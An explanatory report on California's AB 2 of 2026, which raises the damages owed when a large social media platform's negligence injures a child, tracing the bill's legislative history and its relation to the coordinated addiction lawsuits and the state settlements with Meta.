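# California's 2026 law on damages for social media negligence that injures children (AB 2)

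## What did California enact?

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 2 (AB 2), which raises the damages that large social media companies owe when their negligence injures a child. Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable company would take. The company owes the child either $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times the child's proven losses, whichever is larger. The law does not prohibit anything that was previously lawful.

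AB 2 became Chapter 180 of California's 2026 statutes, and its operative text is Section 1714.02 of the Civil Code. Its lead author was Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, a Democrat. AB 2 was one of 13 child-safety bills that Newsom signed on the same day (Jocelyn Wiener, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*, 2026). Some of the others restrict products directly, by barring teenagers from "addictive" social media and limiting their use of chatbots (MLex, *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026).

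### Negligence suits and damages

A negligence suit is a civil case in which a plaintiff who claims to have suffered harm asks a court to make the defendant pay for it. No prosecutor takes part, and nobody goes to prison. A parent or another adult sues on behalf of a child. A person injured in childhood can also sue as an adult, within the usual time limits.

These suits in California rest on an old and very general rule, section 1714(a) of the Civil Code (reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714*). It makes everyone, including corporations, responsible for injuries that their "want of ordinary care or skill" causes to other people. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the California Supreme Court relied on this section to let a guest sue a tenant after a cracked bathroom faucet injured his hand. The tenant knew about the crack and had not warned him.

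A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant had a duty to use care, that the defendant breached that duty, and that the breach caused the injury, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Injuries to children* (2025), a staff analysis of an early version of AB 2. In the faucet case, the tenant's duty was to take reasonable care for the safety of people in the apartment, and the possible breach was her failure to repair the handle or mention it. A suit against a social media company requires proof of the same three things, but each is much harder to argue about when the alleged danger is a feed or a stream of notifications.

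Actual damages compensate a plaintiff for proven losses, such as medical bills and suffering. Punitive damages punish the defendant, and a California plaintiff gets them only by showing malice, oppression or fraud. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded both to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child. Her case, K.G.M., was the first trial from a large group of coordinated suits against social media companies. The jury awarded $3 million in actual damages and $3 million in punitive damages, according to CalMatters' *AB 2* (2026), a page that collects the bill's versions and committee reports. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was responsible for 70 percent, and Google, which owns YouTube, for the rest.

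Statutory damages also go to the plaintiff, but a legislature sets the amount, or a formula for it, in advance. Legislatures tend to use them where losses are hard to measure, or where compensation alone seems too small to change defendants' behavior. AB 2's formula fits both purposes, because the $5,000 figure does not depend on the size of the child's losses and the tripling raises an award well above compensation.

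To the company that pays it, a tripled award looks much like one that includes punitive damages. But under AB 2 a family can get it by proving ordinary negligence, without showing malice or fraud, which is probably the law's largest practical change.

### The text of Section 1714.02

The act itself, the California Legislature's *Injuries to children* (2026), is short, and Section 1714.02 has only five subdivisions.

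Subdivision (a) sets out when a company owes statutory damages and how to calculate them. A company owes them if it "violates subdivision (a) of Section 1714 by causing injury to a child". A court therefore has to find that the company breached the general duty of care and that the breach injured a child. Once the plaintiff has proved this, the company "shall be liable", and the text does not expressly allow a judge to withhold or reduce the award.

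The formula has two branches, and the company owes whichever comes out higher:

- $5,000 for each violation, with a ceiling of $1 million for each child;
- three times the child's actual damages, with no ceiling.

The Legislature did not define "violation". A court might count each harmful feature as a violation, or each day of use, or something else, and damages under the first branch would vary greatly depending on which it chose.

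Subdivision (b) voids any waiver of the section. Without this subdivision, a social media company could try to write into its terms of service that users and their parents give up the enhanced damages.

Subdivision (c) defines a child as anyone under 18. It takes its definition of "social media platform" from the Business and Professions Code, which covers services that let users build profiles, connect with one another and post content. AB 2 adds the requirement that the platform generate more than $100 million a year in gross revenues.

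Under subdivision (d), the new damages are "cumulative" to whatever other law provides, so a company cannot argue that AB 2 has replaced its other obligations. A family with evidence of malice can still ask for punitive damages, and public officials can still enforce consumer protection statutes against the same company. It is less clear how the tripled sum combines with the ordinary award for the same injury, because the text has no instruction on this.

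Subdivision (e) repeals the whole section on 1 January 2035, so the Legislature would have to pass another law to keep the enhanced damages after that date. Lowenthal accepted this eight-year limit while the bill was in the Senate, according to *Injuries to children* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for its June hearing.

The act opens with findings that are not part of Section 1714.02. The Legislature declared that the general duty of care already applies to social media platforms, that children are especially vulnerable on them, and that the biggest platforms deploy features they know injure large numbers of children. It also found that parents, schools and taxpayers unfairly bear the costs. The stated purpose of the heightened damages is to prevent injuries "in the first place", which justifies them more as deterrence than as compensation.

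A judge can use the law's findings to interpret an unclear word, but a plaintiff does not have to prove them. Although the findings describe companies "knowingly causing" severe injuries, Section 1714.02 does not require knowledge. A company that should have noticed a danger but didn't can therefore owe the same tripled damages as one whose executives had read internal research about it.

A severability clause follows. If a court strikes down one part of the act, the parts that can work without it remain in force. For example, a judge who found the tripling invalid could still uphold the $5,000 branch. The last provision makes the act prospective by excluding any case that was pending on or before 1 January 2027, so the plaintiff in K.G.M. and the other families with suits on file by then cannot benefit from it in those suits.

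### No new cause of action

The California Senate Judiciary Committee described AB 2 as offering "only the potential for greater damages" in negligence claims that California law already allowed. A coalition of supporters that included Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told legislators the same thing. AB 2 did not create a cause of action, which is a legal ground for suing someone.

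A family that wants the enhanced damages therefore still has to file and win a negligence suit, as before. The company will usually ask the judge to dismiss the case under the First Amendment or Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If the case survives, the family has to persuade a jury that the company was careless and that this injured the child, and the jury decides the amount of the child's losses. Section 1714.02 applies only after the verdict, when the enhanced damages are calculated from it.

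A family gets nothing from AB 2 if it loses at any earlier point, and probably nothing if it wins only on some other theory, such as strict product liability. Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product whether or not it was careless, so a verdict on that ground alone would not establish a breach of Section 1714.

TechNet, a technology trade association, and allied industry groups disputed this account of the bill. They argued that AB 2 "creates liability for platforms based on third party content" because it would apply to any feature through which a child comes across other people's posts. The committee's staff replied that the bill "does not impose liability on anyone."

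The staff's answer fits the text better. Section 1714.02 mentions neither content nor features, and it applies when a company breaches a duty it already owed. The industry's objection is stronger as a prediction about behaviour. A company that faces three times the damages for the same mistake has more reason to change its product, or to keep teenagers off it, even though its legal duty is unchanged. Lowenthal wanted roughly this response. In a statement to the committees, he described the added liability as an incentive for platforms to protect children "by changing how they operate". He and the trade associations disagreed mainly about whether the changes would be good.

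The law sets no safety standard, bans no specific features, and does not require companies to check users' ages. It also assigns no agency to inspect companies. Its effect depends on private plaintiffs who are willing to sue and able to win.

AB 2 also does not make a losing defendant pay those plaintiffs' legal fees, according to the committee's analysis. Some statutes that let private people sue do require this, which makes small claims worth bringing. Under AB 2, a family's lawyers will normally take their fee out of the award, so a long suit against a very large company may still not be worth the cost for a child with modest losses and few provable violations.

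### Penalties, damages and the $1 million figure

AB 2's official title, "Injuries to children: civil penalties", is misleading. A civil penalty is money that a wrongdoer pays to the government, usually after a public official has sued. New Mexico obtained such penalties from Meta in 2026, after the state's attorney general sued the company under a consumer protection statute for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the jury assessed the maximum of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. AB 2 uses the same $5,000 figure, but the New Mexico penalties were not compensation for any particular child.

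Section 1714.02 provides for "statutory damages" and does not mention penalties. It does not name the recipient, but damages in a negligence case go to the injured plaintiff, with no share for the state, and the committee's staff described the new remedy as one for people whom a platform had harmed as minors.

The title is left over from the bill as Lowenthal introduced it, which referred to "civil penalties". Legislators later rewrote the text without changing the heading. Lowenthal's previous attempt, which CalMatters' *AB 3172* (2024) documents, did become a penalty bill. The version that failed would have sent at least 51 percent of the money to a state fund for teaching adolescents about safe social media use, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

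Legislative staff added to the confusion by referring to increased "penalties" in several analyses of AB 2. One analysis by the Senate Appropriations Committee, which CalMatters reproduces, treats a violation as a deceptive practice under the Unfair Competition Law, a separate statute that lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. The enacted text contains no such provision. If the attorney general collected penalties over the same conduct, they would be authorized by that other statute and separate from what a child receives under AB 2.

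Under its per-violation branch, the statute sets damages at a fixed $5,000 for each violation, up to a maximum of $1 million per child. The Senate Judiciary analysis misstates this in its summary as "$5,000 to $1 million per violation".

The more common mistake is to treat $1 million as the limit on the whole award. ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026), an Associated Press report from the day of the signing, describes the penalties as "up to $1 million per child". That covers the first branch but leaves out the tripling of actual damages, which has no cap. Once a child's actual damages pass about $333,000, tripling them gives more than $1 million, so the cap no longer limits the award. The jury in the K.G.M. case put actual damages at about $3 million.

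## How did the bill reach its final form?

AB 2 was at least the fifth California bill since 2022 aimed at making social media companies liable for designs that injure children. Its formula comes from AB 3172, which Lowenthal introduced in 2024. Senate committees weakened that bill, and the full Senate never voted on it. Lowenthal then reintroduced the stronger early version as AB 2. The new bill did not get its first Senate hearing for more than a year, but it passed without a vote against it.

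### Earlier bills on harmful features

The early bills named particular harms and prohibited the features that caused them. Assemblymember Jordan Cunningham's AB 2408 of 2022 would have barred platforms from using a feature that they knew, or should have known, caused children to become addicted. Senator Nancy Skinner's SB 287 of 2023 also covered algorithms, and its list of harms also included eating disorders and children's harm to themselves or others, according to *AB 3172 (Lowenthal)* (2024), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

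Either bill would have given courts a rule written for social media, so the parties would have had less reason to argue over what ordinary care means for a feed. A plaintiff would still have had to prove that a particular feature caused the addiction or eating disorder.

SB 287 also offered companies a safe harbor, meaning protection from liability if they carried out certain audits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 3172 (Lowenthal)* (2024). AB 2 has no safe harbor. A company can show a jury audits of its features as evidence of care, but the jury may still find it negligent. With a safe harbor, companies would have known more clearly how to avoid liability, but some injured children would have lost their claims.

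AB 2408 died in the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills for their cost to the state. Skinner's SB 680, a near-copy of SB 287, died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. In their bill analyses, Senate staff wrote that SB 287 stopped in Appropriations, but Assembly staff wrote that it reached the Senate floor and did not get a vote.

A narrower liability bill, AB 1394, did become law in 2023, letting victims of commercial sexual exploitation sue platforms over features that were a substantial factor in causing it. But companies were also suing to block a broader 2022 law on the design of online services for children, and supporters of AB 3172 knew about the litigation. Parents Against Social Media Addiction, an advocacy group, told the Assembly committee that AB 3172 "would be difficult to successfully challenge in court". Reducing that legal risk was a good reason to raise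 the damages for breaching an existing duty instead of creating a new one, although the bill's opponents never accepted that it was safe from challenge.

### AB 3172 in 2024

AB 3172 began in February 2024 as a placeholder that would have made minor changes to an unrelated law on how state agencies record where they get personal information. In March, Lowenthal replaced this text with the damages formula. According to Assembly staff, the new version closely followed a recently proposed ballot measure, which may be why its findings began with "The people of the State of California find".

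The March draft made a company liable for "either" $5,000 per violation or three times the child's actual damages, without specifying which. Opponents also pointed out that the $5,000 option, as written, did not require any harm. In April, Lowenthal accepted amendments that made the company owe the larger amount and required a breach of Section 1714. The amendments also moved the formula into its own section to avoid rewriting a very old statute with a large body of case law.

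The Assembly passed this version 65–0 in May. It would have given a family much the same thing as AB 2 does now.

In the Senate, Lowenthal agreed "in response to opposition concerns" to let only public prosecutors (the attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys) seek the extra money, the California Senate Judiciary Committee reported in June. Families could still bring their own negligence suits, but only for the damages that existing law allowed. At least 51 percent of whatever a prosecutor recovered would go to the child.

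Under the Assembly's version, a child with $400,000 in actual damages and few provable violations could have claimed $1.2 million in statutory damages. Under the July version, a prosecutor could have sought the same $1.2 million and passed on at least $612,000 to the child, but the child would have received none of it if no prosecutor took the case. The state Department of Justice expected to need one more deputy attorney general and one legal secretary for this work, at about $500,000 a year, according to a Senate analysis that CalMatters reproduces. With that staff, it probably could not have sued over more than a few children's injuries at a time.

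Legislative staff had classed the earlier version of the bill as having no cost to the state. The concession added one, because state lawyers would now enforce the law, and the day after the July amendments the Senate sent the bill to its Appropriations Committee.

That committee made three more changes and approved the bill 5–1 on 15 August. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024) shows that the final version applies only to a company that "knowingly and willfully" breaches its duty of care. A prosecutor would therefore have needed evidence of what the company knew, such as internal research or warnings from employees. A company that carelessly failed to look for a danger would have owed no penalty. In June, when the text still required only negligence, Lowenthal had already described the bill as aimed at companies that "knowingly offered" harmful products.

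The committee also lowered the cap on the $5,000-per-violation damages from $1 million to $250,000, so a company would reach it after 50 violations instead of 200. It removed the words "per child" from the cap as well, and a company could have argued that the $250,000 covered all the children in a case together. The alternative of three times actual damages remained uncapped, so the lower cap would have mattered most where a child had modest losses but could prove many violations.

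The committee's last change, though, redirected the child's 51 percent of the penalty to the state fund for social media education, so the size of the penalty no longer mattered to a family's finances. The child with $400,000 in losses would have received none of it and could have recovered only the ordinary damages available without the bill.

Despite these concessions, all seven opposing organizations, including the technology trade association NetChoice, were still listed as opponents on 18 August. On 31 August, the Senate moved AB 3172 to its inactive file at Senator Gonzalez's request. Bills can return from that file during the same session, but the two-year session was ending and the bill died there. No reason for the request appears in the bill's official history or the staff analyses.

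### The return to the original formula

When Lowenthal introduced AB 2 on 2 December 2024, it was only a statement that the Legislature intended to pass a law on the subject. In March 2025 he added the full text, which was identical to the version of AB 3172 that the Assembly privacy committee had approved a year earlier, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2 (Lowenthal)* (2025). The new bill therefore left out every concession he had made on AB 3172 in the Senate.

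| | AB 3172 as the Assembly passed it, May 2024 | AB 3172 as last amended, August 2024 | AB 2 as enacted, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault required | Negligence | Knowing and willful breach | Negligence |
| Who can seek the extra money | The injured child | Public prosecutors | The injured child |
| Amount per violation | $5,000, up to $1 million per child | $5,000, up to $250,000 | $5,000, up to $1 million per child |
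| Alternative, if larger | Three times actual damages | Three times actual damages | Three times actual damages |
| Who receives it | The child | At least 51% to a state fund; the rest unassigned | The child |
| Cases covered | None pending on or before 1 January 2025 | Conduct from 1 January 2026 | None pending on or before 1 January 2027 |
| Expiry | None | None | 1 January 2035 |

The main changes to AB 2's wording came in April 2025, as LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB2 Compare Versions* (2025) shows. The March text applied to a company that violated Section 1714 "and breaches its responsibility of ordinary care and skill to a child". A reader could have thought this created a second, special duty to children. Lowenthal replaced the phrase with "by causing injury to a child", which ties the damages to an actual injury and leaves the existing duty unchanged.

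He also removed the phrase "in addition to any other remedy" from the sentence that imposes the damages. The phrase would have supported a claim to the tripled sum on top of the ordinary award. The "cumulative" clause stayed in, so that claim is still arguable. Senate staff kept using the deleted phrase in their summaries until August 2026, more than a year after he removed it.

Joe Patterson, a Republican assemblymember, joined Lowenthal as an author at the same time. The Assembly passed the bill 66–0 on 12 May 2025, with 13 members not voting.

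### Supporters and opponents

Common Sense Media sponsored both AB 3172 and AB 2. In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside organization that proposes the bill and campaigns for it alongside the legislator. The Los Angeles County Office of Education co-sponsored AB 2 in 2025, arguing that schools and businesses serving young people are already accountable for keeping them safe and that social media companies should meet the same standard.

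Other supporters included the California School Boards Association, the Consumer Federation of California, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego's law school, and several parents' groups. Among Republicans, Fred Whitaker, then chair of the party in Orange County, had backed AB 3172, arguing that a company could avoid all liability if it would "simply exercise reasonable care not to harm children".

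Most of the opponents represented business:

- the California Chamber of Commerce;
- TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and Chamber of Progress, which speak for technology companies;
- the Civil Justice Association of California, which lobbies for limits on lawsuits.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights nonprofit, also opposed both bills. It objected to AB 2's return to a negligence standard after AB 3172 had moved to knowing and willful breaches. The opponents argued that the bills conflicted with federal law and the First Amendment, and several predicted that platforms would restrict or exclude teenagers.

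TechNet objected that companies could not tell what would count as a violation, since parents in the same household might disagree about what harms their child. It also argued that large damages "decoupled from a plaintiff's actual harm" would attract frivolous suits. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff answered in April 2025 that a plaintiff would still have to prove every element of negligence, and called the companies' real financial risk "arguably quite minimal".

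TechNet reasonably objected to the undefined word "violation" and to the $5,000 branch. But the April amendments had limited payment to cases where a child was injured, so a parent's disapproval of a feature would not be enough. The staff's estimate of the risk looks less accurate now, because the K.G.M. verdict came less than a year later.

### Delay in the Senate and the final votes

AB 2 reached the Senate in May 2025. Lowenthal cancelled two Judiciary Committee hearings in June, the committee postponed a third in July, and nothing more happened until 27 April 2026, according to the bill history on CalMatters. The history doesn't give reasons for the cancellations or the postponement, and the staff analyses don't discuss the delay.

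The bill started moving again about a month after the K.G.M. verdict. The verdict may have prompted the revival, but neither the bill's history nor the analyses include a legislator's explanation for it. The verdict did become part of the argument for the bill. The Senate privacy committee's analysis described it at length in June. In August, the Assembly's final analysis cited recent verdicts and settlements to support the view that negligence claims can survive Section 230. The Assembly's 2025 analysis had made the same point without them.

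The Senate made only two amendments, neither of which changed the formula. On 22 June 2026, it moved the cutoff for pending cases from 1 January 2026 to 1 January 2027. This looks like a routine adjustment for a bill running a year late, but it prevents families that first sued during 2026 from seeking the enhanced damages in those suits. The old date would have let them do so once the law took effect. On 2 July, the Senate added the eight-year sunset.

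Three Senate committees approved the bill, by votes of 6–0, 11–0 and 4–0. The full Senate passed it 37–0 on 27 August, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's amendments 73–0 the next day.

AB 2's committee votes were closer than they look. A California bill needs votes from a majority of a committee's members, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. In the Appropriations Committee, AB 2 got exactly the four votes it needed, and the other three members did not vote. The published tallies do not separate abstentions from absences.

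The bill drew no opposing votes in 2026, and the Assembly had already approved the same formula twice without a vote against it, well before any jury had ruled against a social media company. Across both of Lowenthal's bills, the only recorded vote against passage was Senator Brian Jones's in the Appropriations Committee in 2024. AB 3172 failed because the Senate never voted on it, and AB 2 nearly failed for the same reason when its hearings did not take place. The opponents do not seem to have made a deal, since TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Civil Justice Association and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were all still listed against the bill two weeks before it passed.

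## How does the law differ from families' earlier lawsuits?

AB 2 raises the damages in a kind of lawsuit that thousands of families had filed before Newsom signed the law. Those families relied on several legal theories at once, and compensation for a child's losses was much the same whichever theory a jury accepted. AB 2 can triple the damages, but only with a finding of negligence.

### The suits filed since 2022

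Most of the plaintiffs are young people and their parents. They accuse Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, of designing platforms to keep children hooked, and blame that design for depression, anxiety, eating disorders and self-harm. School districts have sued the same companies to recover what they spend on students' mental health. The companies deny the allegations. They point to the tools they have released for parents and to users' good experiences online, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026).

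When suits in different California courts turn on the same question, the state can send them all to one judge, so that several judges do not answer it differently. Hundreds of social media suits went to the Los Angeles Superior Court in this way in 2022, and Judge Carolyn Kuhl presides over them. Federal courts have a similar procedure, multidistrict litigation, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland presides over the federal group. Each group had grown to more than 3,000 cases by November 2026, according to Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*

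In both groups, each family keeps its own suit, has to prove its own child's injury, and receives its own damages, unlike in a class action, where one judgment covers everybody. Each group's judge decides the shared legal questions once and then holds a few bellwether trials, single cases chosen to show how juries respond to the common evidence. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bansal that bellwethers should show whether the claims are likely to succeed and what each one is worth.

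The Los Angeles rulings are usually the ones that matter for families living in California. Federal courts generally cannot hear a state-law dispute between citizens of the same state, and Meta, Google and Snap are all headquartered in California. A Californian family that sues one of them for negligence, with or without a claim for damages under AB 2, will therefore normally end up in state court.

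### What each theory requires

The families in Los Angeles sued all the companies for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, and sued Meta alone for fraudulent concealment, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. If an app sent a 13-year-old girl notifications all night, and she lost sleep and became depressed, her family could sue under any of these theories. Under each, the family would have to prove causation, usually by showing that what the company did or failed to do was a substantial factor in her depression, meaning that it contributed in more than a trivial way.

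Strict liability for defective design is the legal theory that depends least on how the company behaved. The California Supreme Court established strict product liability in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff has been able to prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or by showing that the design caused the injury, in which case the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The girl's family could win either way even if the company had tested its notifications thoroughly and had no reason to think them harmful.

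To win on strict liability for failure to warn, the family would have to show that night-time notifications posed a substantial danger that was known or knowable from the science of the time, that ordinary users would not have recognized the danger, and that the company gave no adequate warning. This claim is close to negligence because it depends on what the company could have known. But the company could not defend itself by showing that a reasonable competitor would also have given no warning.

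A negligent design claim over the same notifications would concern the company's decision to design them that way. A jury would weigh the burden of a safer design against how likely and how serious the company knew, or should have known, the harm to be. The burden seems small, because a company can fairly easily switch off a child's notifications at night. The family would still have to persuade the jury that a reasonable company would have done so.

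General negligence covers any careless conduct, including what a company does after designing the product. The girl's parents could claim that the company ignored reports from other parents, or that it did too little to find out which of its users were children. In the K.G.M. case, the jury found that Meta and Google were negligent in both designing and operating their platforms and should have warned users of the danger, according to Claims Journal.

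To prove fraudulent concealment, a family must show that the company knew of an important fact, such as a study linking its notifications to depression, had a duty to disclose it, and hid it to deceive. The family must also show that they did not know the fact and would have acted differently if they had, perhaps by deleting the app. This is much harder to prove than carelessness, but the same evidence can support punitive damages.

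### Are platforms "products"?

Strict liability applies to products, not services. A patient injured by a surgeon has to prove that the surgeon was careless, but a patient injured by a defective pacemaker may not have to prove that anyone was. Courts have mostly applied the rule to physical goods, and have extended it to other things when people buy and use them in a similar way. Social media apps are hard to classify because they are standardized and sold (through advertising) on a huge scale, but each user sees something different.

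On 13 October 2023, Kuhl rejected the families' strict liability claims, ruling that the platforms were not products under that doctrine. She allowed their negligence claims to continue, along with their fraudulent concealment claim against Meta.

Kuhl gave three reasons. The platforms are not tangible and do not resemble tangible products closely enough. The risks and benefits of a social media site's design are also hard to weigh, because the site's function is hard to define. A jury can compare two lawnmowers by asking whether the safer one still cuts grass, but people use Instagram for many purposes, such as following friends, selling clothes and watching strangers cook. Finally, Kuhl thought it more accurate to regard a platform's dealings with its users as a course of conduct, which the company carries out through algorithms.

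This last reason also explains why the negligence claims survived. If a feed is a company's continuous conduct toward a user, tailored to that user, a court can ask whether the company acts with reasonable care. The families had also alleged that the interactive features addict and harm children regardless of what other people post, and Kuhl held that Section 230 did not bar such claims.

Gonzalez Rogers took a different approach in the federal cases a month later. The companies had argued that their platforms were services, and the families had argued that they were products. She asked whether each feature that the families called defective was more like a physical good or more like ideas and expression, rather than classifying a whole platform as a product or a service. She allowed the families to treat some features as products, including parental controls, age verification and filters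 that alter a user's face. She had already excluded several other features from the design claims, including recommendation algorithms, largely because of Section 230.

Her method seems better suited to apps that bundle many functions. A parental lock does much the same job on a phone as on a medicine cabinet, and it is not obvious why a manufacturer should be liable for a faulty lock only when the lock is a physical object. Kuhl's reasoning is more persuasive for the feed, where the alleged danger comes from a long interaction with a particular child.

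Both judges ruled on the families' complaints before any trial, so they had to assume the alleged facts were true. Neither ruling binds other courts, so a different California judge could decide that some features are products, and a family suing after AB 2 takes effect might be able to use strict liability again. Negligence is still the safer choice for the family, since both judges let negligence claims proceed.

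### Which verdicts trigger the enhanced damages

Since AB 2 requires a breach of Section 1714, a family that wins only on strict liability probably cannot claim the enhanced damages.

Suppose the girl with the night-time notifications proves $600,000 in actual damages. If the jury finds the company liable only under strict liability, she receives that amount. If it also finds the company negligent, AB 2's second branch gives her $1.8 million. Strict liability is easier for a family to prove but would now pay a third as much, so her lawyers would want to ask the jury about negligence separately, even if they were confident of winning without it.

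A verdict for negligent design almost certainly triggers AB 2. Section 1714 covers lack of ordinary care in general, with no exception for people who design things, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the enhanced damages as available in existing claims "sounding in negligence". In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), a suit against a gun manufacturer, the California Supreme Court said that a plaintiff who brings a product claim as negligence has to prove negligence as well as a defect, so a jury that accepts such a claim has found the lack of ordinary care that Section 1714 requires. A company could still argue that negligent design belongs to product liability law, which has its own requirements, and that a verdict under it is not a finding about Section 1714, but *Merrill* makes this a weak argument.

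The argument that a design verdict falls outside AB 2 may not arise in Kuhl's court. She does not regard the platforms as products, so families there argue about design within ordinary negligence, and Senate staff described the K.G.M. verdict simply as one for negligently designing the platforms. If other judges follow her, companies would have little room to make the argument in their courts either.

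It is less clear whether AB 2's damages apply if a family wins only on fraudulent concealment. Section 1714(a) makes people responsible for the results of their "willful acts" as well as for carelessness, so a company that deliberately hides a danger has arguably violated it too. The legislative staff discussed AB 2 only as a remedy for negligence, but a court might prefer the broader reading because it would be strange for a company to owe a child three times the damages for carelessness but not for deceit. The question will probably come up rarely, because a family with evidence of concealment will nearly always be able to prove negligence as well.

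### The second Los Angeles trial

Juries have had few chances to apply any of these theories. After the K.G.M. verdict, the next bellwether trial in an individual's case was due in July 2026, but TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled with the plaintiff, a teenager from Florida, who then dropped the case against Meta.

Kuhl next combined the suits of two teenagers, 18-year-old K.D.B. from Mississippi and 16-year-old S.J. from Illinois, into a single trial. They said that features such as push notifications, view counts and "Snapstreaks", which count the days in a row that two users have sent each other pictures, had worsened their mental health, according to ABC News' *Jury selection set to begin in Los Angeles* (2026). TikTok and YouTube settled weeks before the trial, leaving Meta and Snap.

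Both companies said they would contest the case. Snap stressed that its app opens to a camera rather than a feed. Meta said that K.D.B. had used TikTok far more than Instagram or Facebook, and that "her personal circumstances were a substantial factor in her struggles". Even if the jury had agreed, it could still have found Meta liable, because an injury can have more than one substantial factor under California law.

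Jury selection began on 28 October 2026. Two days later, the lawyers told Kuhl that Meta had settled with K.D.B., according to *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). Snap, the last defendant left, settled with both teenagers on 2 November, CBS News reported in *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026). The trial ended during jury selection, before opening statements. The terms of all the settlements are confidential.

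These settlements are probably good for the plaintiffs, but they give other families little information. Goldman told Bansal that bellwethers are supposed to work as a statistical sample, and that "we still don't get the data that we need" when the parties settle. Gregory Dickinson, an assistant professor at the University of Nebraska, thought the companies were settling even cases they might win, because they have decent arguments about causation but are unpopular with juries. If he is right, a settlement is weak evidence that a jury would have found the company negligent.

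A settlement normally involves no finding of negligence, and without one a company owes no statutory damages under AB 2. But the law can still raise the price of settling. Ignoring legal costs, a family with a 40 percent chance of proving negligence and $500,000 in actual damages has a claim worth about $200,000 on average under ordinary negligence law. With the damages tripled, the claim is worth about $600,000, and a cautious company might pay more than that to avoid a trial. If most cases continue to settle, much of AB 2's effect will be on private negotiations, where outsiders will find it hard to measure.

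Individual settlements also do not usually require a company to change its product for other users. After Snap settled, Mark Lanier, the lead trial lawyer for the two teenagers, said that teenagers needed "real design changes that protect kids, not case-by-case patches". State governments have come closer to getting such design changes.

### Suits by state governments

New Mexico won $375 million in penalties from Meta in March 2026, the same week as the K.G.M. verdict. At $5,000 per violation, that total means the jury counted 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act.

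That verdict differs from a family's negligence award in what the plaintiff had to prove and who receives the money. The attorney general did not have to prove that Meta had injured a particular child, which is often the hardest part of a family's case. But New Mexico's statute reserves these penalties for willful violations, so proving carelessness would not have been enough. The money goes to the state, and a child harmed by Instagram would have to sue separately for compensation.

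The largest public case came to trial in Oakland in August 2026, before Gonzalez Rogers. California and 28 other states alleged that Meta had collected children's data in breach of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Four of them (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) were also the first to try claims under their own consumer protection laws, according to Bansal's *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (2026). California relied on its False Advertising Law and Unfair Competition Law, as FOX 10 Phoenix reported in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*. The eight jurors had only an advisory role, and the judge was to make the final decision.

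She never had to make it, because on 26 August, little more than a week into the trial, Meta agreed to settle without admitting wrongdoing. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to the Alabama Attorney General (2026). That is many more states than had joined the Oakland suit. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, MLex (2026) reported. It will owe another $5 billion if its competitors make similar commitments, for a total of up to $17.1 billion. The frequently quoted figure of $18 billion includes a separate agreement with Texas, as AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) shows.

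For teenagers, Meta also agreed to limit daily use of its apps, restrict late-night access, disable some filters and hide like counts. When announced, the settlement still needed a court's approval, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Once a judge enters these terms as a judgment, the states can go back to court if Meta breaks them. A family that wins under AB 2 receives money but no such order, so the company can keep the feature and risk paying again.

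James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, credited California's pending bills and the evidence emerging at the trial with helping to bring about the settlement, in a statement quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). AB 2 was one of those bills, and the Senate passed it the next day. But Steyer's organization sponsored AB 2 and had an interest in crediting the bills. Meta also had a more immediate reason to settle, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was expected to testify at the trial.

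Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, criticized the conditional $5 billion as a bounty that a company pays state officials for imposing rules on its competitors, and could find no precedent for it. TikTok then made a similar deal with Alabama, which receives $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle. Such deals give states a financial reason to favor one company's preferred rules. Private suits under AB 2 do not raise this problem, because what a child receives does not depend on what other companies or states agree to.

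The states keep the money from these settlements. Alabama's share of the Meta agreement, for example, is $117,103,721. A state may decide to spend its share on young people's mental health, but no child has a right to any of it. The agreement also does not directly affect the suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Some school districts were preparing for a federal bellwether trial in November 2026, according to Law360's *TikTok Backs School District In MDL Trial Witness Fight*.

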